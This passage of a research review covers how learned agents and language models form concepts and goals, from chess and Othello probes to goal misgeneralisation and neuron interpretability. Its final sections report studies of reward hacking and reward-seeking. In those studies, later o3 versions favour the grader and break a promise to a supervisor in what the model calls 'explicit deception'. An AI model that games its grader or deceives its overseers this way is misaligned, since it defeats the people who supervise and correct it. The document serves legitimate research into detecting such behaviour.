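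After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it chose in positions that involved the same concepts. Four people are a small sample, and practice may also have helped. The concepts were filtered in a way that favoured those that are easy to teach, so the result doesn't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned.

### The board inside an Othello model

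Othello-GPT is a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without being shown a board or the rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from the model's activations whether that square was black, white or empty. Probes that were small neural networks were accurate, but linear probes did poorly. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match that board.

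Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the Othello model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes read this well, whereas earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. Let $m$ be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let $p$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when $mp=1$. If the network stores $m$ and $p$ separately, no weighted sum of the two gives their product, for the same reason that no Markov reward could express the goal of taking exactly one tablet a day. An agent whose goals were weighted sums of these features could aim to own many discs, but could not aim to have many black discs on the board regardless of whose turn it was.

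Nanda and colleagues could also control the model's moves by adding simple vectors to its activations. This is strong evidence that the model uses this version of the board, stronger than probe results alone. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer model, so a model may not need much computation to produce a readable board.

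A probe may learn the board from its own labelled examples rather than read it from the model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) addressed this problem by testing several language models with a method originally used to match words between two languages without a dictionary. In some cases, the method matched the models' internal representations to squares on the board with up to 99% accuracy, without being given any example pairs.

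### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban without an explicit world model. The agent's network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

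Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts about the agent's own future: the direction from which it will next step onto a square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Probes that used only the 32 numbers for a square predicted these directions far better than probes that used the raw board. Together, the predictions for all squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving.

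Bush and colleagues tested the intervention on levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
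|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results with random vectors varied widely, so the comparison is most convincing for the box's route in the third layer. The agent also began to benefit from waiting as the two concepts emerged in training. The reward is not defined in terms of routes, so the agent apparently learned these concepts because they help it solve puzzles.

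*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how another Sokoban network extends its plans and where this fails. On a 40-by-40 board, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed the level. After the researchers adjusted its weights, the agent was halfway through the level by step 100. A concept that works on ordinary boards may therefore fail on larger ones.

### Goals that agree during training

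An agent may have the concepts a goal requires and still learn a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. This differs from a failure of competence, such as getting lost or stuck.

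Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and pits to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so rewarding the agent for getting the coin or for reaching the end would have given the same reward in every successful run. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that such an agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50% just by running into it.

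Different parts of the same agent can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. The CoinRun agent has a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses moves. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases, away from the positions to which the critic gave the highest values.

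Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make an agent pursue coins elsewhere. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a much larger area before the agent stopped relying on location.

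*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst expected regret instead of maximising their average score. Regret is the difference between an agent's score and the best possible score. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 100. An agent that gets the coin in every level except that one still gets 99% of the best average score, but its regret on that level is as large as it can be. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average allows goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the worst expected regret does not. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the minimax regret policy. They also need access to some levels where the two goals differ.

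### Editing the goal of a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network of one of the agents from the cheese maze. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five area of squares in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, three measures of distance predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path to it.

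Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving agent and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more effectively, so the network must have other ways to detect it.

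Researchers computed a "cheese vector" for a maze-solving agent, the difference between its activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent avoid the corner. The vectors therefore don't work like weights in a reward function that a designer can turn up or down.

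### Do readable features require varied training?

Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws in a network trained on CoinRun. To test whether the agent used them, they edited its weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. That share was 32.20% when the buzzsaws themselves were invisible, so the edit removed only part of the agent's ability to detect them.

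They found such features only after training on many different levels. This led to the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network usually forms readable features at a particular level of detail, such as that of whole objects, when its training data vary enough at that level, and not otherwise. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable features were indeed about objects. To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of eight features in each network made sense. The averages of their results are:

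| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only a few levels can memorise them and doesn't need to recognise objects. Hilton and colleagues hypothesise that more varied training levels lead to more readable features, but they call this "highly unproven". Two researchers judged readability subjectively, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one rated 52.5% of the features readable and the other only 8.75%. They could also partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

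Varied levels don't ensure that the agent learns the intended goal. Hilton's network had a feature for coins even though the coin was always at the end of the level. A background shape that looked like a coin briefly raised the network's estimate of success from 95% to 98%. Langosco's agents also trained on a huge variety of levels, yet they ran past the coin. To learn a goal about coins, an agent needs levels where the coin's position varies independently of the end of the level.

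### Values built from existing concepts

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory as an explanation of how such goals form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a person enjoys seeing a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, extends the idea to artificial agents. On this view, a reward can strengthen only concepts that the agent already has and is using when the reward arrives.

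A simple learning rule shows why this might happen. Suppose an agent approaches an object with probability $\pi=\sigma(\sum_i w_if_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. After a reward $r$ for approaching, a standard policy-gradient step changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,r\,(1-\pi)\,f_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A feature the agent doesn't have contributes $f_i=0$, so its weight stays the same. If the end of a level registers twice as strongly as the coin and the two always appear together, the end gets twice the weight. Its total influence $w_if_i$ is then four times as large, and it wins when someone moves the coin. Once the agent nearly always succeeds, $1-\pi$ is close to zero, and a feature that it learns later gains little weight.

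In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects such as a red cross in mazes, then trained most of them on a second object. They then had 108 agents choose between the objects in each of 276 pairs, many of them new to the agents. In 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

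Agents trained on one object and then another kept some of their preference for the first object's features, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agents came to value that feature more and learned to value the new colour much less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences significantly. A model that applied policy gradients to a few variables, instead of the whole network, predicted these preferences well, including for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to.

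In general, it is harder to predict which feature will dominate. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite. Their agent, trained to reach yellow lines, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The maze agent's choice depended on how close the cheese was, which fits the claim that values depend on context. But distance predicted only some of its choices, and Turner supervised that study. Brown and Young's single scores suggest more uniform preferences, although they averaged over 100 mazes per pair, which would hide effects of distance.

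AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent are harder to reconcile with a strict version of the theory. Both started with random weights and formed their concepts during the same training that taught them to win. In AlphaZero, king safety and mobility began to affect evaluations at about the time many concepts became readable. Allchin's experiments also showed that reward can sometimes teach an agent a distinction it lacks. The learning rule above leaves this out because it treats the features as fixed, whereas training a neural network changes both the features and their weights.

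The theory is more plausible for an agent that has learned a rich model of the world before it receives any reward. A direct test would be to teach the same concept to some agents before the reward and to others afterwards, then compare their goals. Brown and Young varied the order of the rewarded objects, but they didn't control when the agents learned the concepts.

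## Which human concepts appear in language and vision models

Large language models learn to predict text before their developers train them with rewards, so by then they may already represent many of the human concepts a goal could use. To find out which ones, researchers compare the models with human judgements, because only people can say whether a beetle seems more like a bison or an abacus. This is harder than testing for chess concepts, because a program can work out whether a queen is under attack.

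### Grouping objects as people do

The usual test presents three objects and asks which is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object sets the context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, tomato and milk may not go together, because milk and wine are both drinks, a more specific kind of food.

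*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes THINGS, a database of 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people, who judged photographs of 1,854 objects. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200. To predict the rest, researchers give each object a list $x$ of scores on a few dozen dimensions and fit the scores to the choices. The probability that object $k$ is the odd one out is then

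$$\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose the dimensions are "food" and "drink", and the scores are (1, 0) for tomato, (1, 1) for milk and wine, and (0, 0) for a table. Among tomato, milk and table, the table is the odd one out with probability $e/(e+2)$, or 58%. If wine replaces the table, the tomato is the odd one out with the same probability.

In 2025 Du and colleagues fitted such scores to choices made by people, the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), each set of choices yielded 66 dimensions, and the models' dimensions were easy to interpret. Some reflected categories, such as "animal-related", and others reflected appearance, such as "fine-grained pattern". The models' dimensions matched the human ones well, and also matched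 activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

A model can pick the same odd one out as a person but for a different reason. Given a tomato, a cherry and a table, either category or colour could lead someone to leave out the table. Given a tomato, a banana and a red ball, grouping by category leaves out the ball, while grouping by colour leaves out the banana. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) therefore compares the dimensions behind the choices instead of a single similarity score. In the vision model it examined, the choices were based on a mixture of visual and semantic dimensions.

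Models also predict people's choices imperfectly. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a language model's representations of words to predict the choices in THINGS. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and disagreement among people limits accuracy to about 67.67%. The model's accuracy was below that limit, but the model used only words, whereas the people had seen photographs.

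*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that making vision models larger had essentially no effect on how well they matched human judgements. The training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A linear transformation learned from one set of human judgements substantially improved the match with two other sets. Such a transformation can't add information, so the networks already contained much of the structure in human judgements but weighted it wrongly.

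A model's concepts can also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested GPT-3 with feature lists, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. Concept similarities estimated from GPT-3's odd-one-out choices explained 80% of the variance in those estimated from people's choices. But similarities from one of GPT-3's tasks explained less than half of the variance in those from its other two, while people's answers were consistent across tasks. GPT-3 is several generations old, and current models may be more consistent. If they aren't, rewards built from a model's answers to different kinds of questions may express different goals.

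*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) retrained vision models to match human judgements. A teacher model learned from the THINGS dataset, and other models learned to reproduce the teacher's similarities between images. In one of three test settings, the retrained models gave the majority's answer more than 89.21% of the time, which was the level of agreement among people. This is possible because a model can follow the majority more consistently than any one person does. The models improved less on fine-grained comparisons.

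### Do large models converge on one representation?

If different models formed the same concepts, a goal stated for one could carry over to another. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that representations converge as models become more capable, even when the models have different architectures and training data, or when one processes images and another processes text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the hypothesis by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality.

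To measure convergence, researchers give two models the same $n$ items, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. They find each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and compute the average overlap:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

A second measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares all the similarities at once. Let $K$ and $L$ be the two models' tables of similarities between items, after subtracting the average representation in each model. Then

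$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Both measures equal 1 for identical representations, but unrelated ones don't score 0. If each model gives every one of $n$ items $d$ independent random numbers, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for 100 numbers per item and 0.5 for 1,000. Larger models usually give each item more numbers, so their scores can rise even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, which gives models with more layers more chances of a high score.

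*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one model and measuring how high the scores rise by chance. After this correction, the upward trend with model size largely disappeared for CKA and two other global measures, but remained clear for neighbour overlap. Larger models therefore increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

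In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the global trend may have disappeared because of the way Gröger and colleagues corrected the maximum over layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also point out that neighbour overlap is one of the weakest forms of agreement, while the hypothesis is about one of the strongest.

Distances between concepts matter for goals, even when two models agree on each concept's nearest neighbour. Suppose one model places a scratch, a sprain and a fracture at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10. Each injury has the same nearest neighbour in both models. But if the penalty for an injury is proportional to its position, a fracture is as bad as three sprains in the first model and as bad as ten in the second. If an agent had to risk either one fracture or five sprains, and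 both outcomes were equally likely, it would risk the fracture under the first model and the sprains under the second.

Researchers also disagree about how much the models share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models had a similarity score (CKA) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and the paper concludes that learning makes representations more different. This result shows that a high score has to be compared with a baseline. It is weaker evidence against the convergence hypothesis,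 which is about trained models of different ability, not untrained ones.

Even a perfect match between two models' representations wouldn't show that they share a human concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that converging models may have picked up the same spurious correlation. For example, two CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level could have identical representations, and both could fail to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The conditions for natural latents, which guarantee that one agent's concept translates into another's, are stricter than requiring a high similarity score.

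### Why some features dominate

A network may represent one feature much more strongly than another that it uses just as much. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Hermann and colleagues trained models to compute several features of their inputs, varying how complex and how common each feature was and when the models learned it. These properties had little effect on how much each feature influenced the models' outputs, but the models represented simple, common and early-learned features more strongly.

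Simple features have an advantage partly because networks tend to learn them first. In a 2025 follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues reported that training on the hard feature first reduced this advantage but did not eliminate it. They suggest that the form of the feature also matters. All the natural ways to represent a linear feature (a weighted sum of the inputs) are equivalent up to a linear transformation, whereas a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not equivalent in this way.

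This bias can distort a learned reward. Suppose an assistant's owner cares about politeness, $p$, and twice as much about keeping secrets, $c$, where each is 1 or −1 and the two are unrelated. The true reward is $p+2c$. The network represents politeness strongly, as $3p$, and secrecy weakly, as $c/3$. A designer fits weights $w$ to these two activations $z$ by minimising

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(r-w^\top z)^2\bigr]+\|w\|^2.$$

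The second term is a common penalty on large weights. The result is $0.9p+0.2c$, because the penalty discourages the large weight needed to amplify a weak signal. A polite answer that reveals a secret now scores 0.7, although its true reward is −1, and a rude answer that keeps the secret scores −0.7, although its true reward is 1. The network represents secrecy, and a smaller penalty would recover the right order, but the designer would first have to suspect the problem.

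Similarity tests have the same weakness. In this network, a difference in politeness adds 81 times as much to the squared distance between two answers as a difference in secrecy. An odd-one-out test would probably miss secrecy, even though the network uses it.

Many moral concepts are complex and relatively rare in text, and both properties make a model's representation of them weaker. Whether an act is a betrayal depends on what one person promised, what another relied on and who knew about it, and text contains far more rudeness than betrayal. A model may therefore represent betrayal weakly and in a form that a linear probe detects poorly, even if it can discuss betrayal well. A reward learned from a few examples could then depend on a simpler feature, such as an angry tone. This is an inference from Lampinen and colleagues' work, which tested artificial features rather than moral concepts.

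### Do single neurons carry single concepts?

It would be much easier to check which concepts a goal could use if each neuron stood for a single concept. A neuron in a language model outputs one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the model's activations. For years many researchers thought it was hopeless to study individual neurons because some responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

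Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons don't mix unrelated jobs. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand another 2% to 4%. Some apparent mixtures are natural extensions of one job. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

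Cammarata also trained image models that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller models had neurons for broad concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which the larger models split into neurons for specific cars. If this holds in general, a small network loses distinctions by merging similar things, much as a state abstraction with few states does. People could then guess which goals the network can't express, which would be hard if it merged things at random.

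Other studies support much of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function or one that was far more important than the rest, although some had several functions and no clearly dominant one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

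*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The same neuron could still be used for different subjects at different times. For example, one neuron added "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

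inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. They tested 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token (a word or part of a word) rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron is readable, a person who wants to explain one prediction of a large model has more of them to read.

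Even if each neuron represented one concept, some human concepts might have no dedicated neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. A goal doesn't need a dedicated neuron either, because a reward can be a weighted sum of many neurons' activations.

### From a readable concept to a goal

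As with the game-playing agents, a probe can show that a language model has a concept, and editing the activations can show that the concept affects its behaviour. Neither method shows that the concept is part of the model's goal. To test this, researchers need situations where pursuing the concept and pursuing something correlated with it lead to different actions.

There is evidence that models have a concept of harm and that it can affect their behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by the text that activated them and by what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. This shows that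 a designer can use the concept to change behaviour, but not that avoiding harm is one of the models' goals.

OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios produced broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in areas outside its training and became harder to corrupt with hostile role-play instructions. The effect was much weaker on other models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve. These results don't show whether training made truthfulness the model's goal, because a model that had learned to give whatever answers a grader rewards could also produce them.

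### Goals that need the concept of a grader

A model with a richer representation can express more goals, including unwanted ones. If a model with 20 abstract states learns a yes-or-no distinction that splits each state in two, the number of goals that mark each state as good or bad rises from about a million to about a trillion, including all the old goals. One distinction a capable model may learn is whether the automated grader that scores its answers would approve.

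Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. A model reward-hacks if it gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It is reward-seeking if it works out what would be rewarded and acts on that. An agent in a boat-racing game reward-hacked by going round in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward model and so couldn't seek reward in this sense. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it behaves as its designers intended only because it expects a grader to notice cheating.

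Ordinary tests can't separate a model that follows its developers' intentions from one that follows the grader, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believes. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Take the style that the grader prefers in the first copy's documents. If the first copy uses this style at a rate $r_1$ and the second copy uses it at a rate $r_2$, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

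$$\ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}-\ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues use this scale because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The method assumes that the model has concepts of its grader, user and developer that match the ones in the documents. Højmark and colleagues think any capable model has good reason to form them, since the user is whoever it talks to and the grader assigns its reward. They first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

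They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with any other party. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the others.

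A further experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
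| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, the late version described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out, breaking a promise even though it clearly had the concept of a broken promise.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for training environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so it was using that representation.

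*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't always make a model side with the grader. Training that rewards cheating may increase this tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model.

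A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a law from evolutionary biology to describe this. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of an answer before and after a training step, let $\omega=p'/p$, and let $t$ measure the trait in that answer. The average of $\omega$ under $p$ is 1, so

$$\mathbb E_{p'}[t]-\mathbb E_p[t]=\mathbb E_p[\omega t]-\mathbb E_p[\omega]\,\mathbb E_p[t]=\operatorname{Cov}_p(\omega,t).$$

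Suppose half of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader, and 60% of those pass the tests, compared with 40% of the rest. If a training step multiplies the probability of passing answers by 1.2 and of failing ones by 0.8, the share with reasoning about the grader rises from 50% to 52%. This happens whether the reasoning helps answers pass or just tends to appear alongside something else that does.

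*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Varied training could be one such pressure, since it may favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose training includes 10,000 successful episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there and a habit of working out what the grader rewards can each be reinforced 10,000 times. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced only 100 times, while the habit can still be reinforced 10,000 times.

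Varied training worked for the CoinRun agent because levels with the coin in different places separated the coin from the end of the level. Varied training doesn't work the same way for reward-seeking, because the grader determines the reward in every environment. A model that predicts the grader correctly never scores worse than one that does what its developers intended, and it scores better where the grader makes mistakes. Designers could instead try to erase the concept of a grader, but current methods may not be able to. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.
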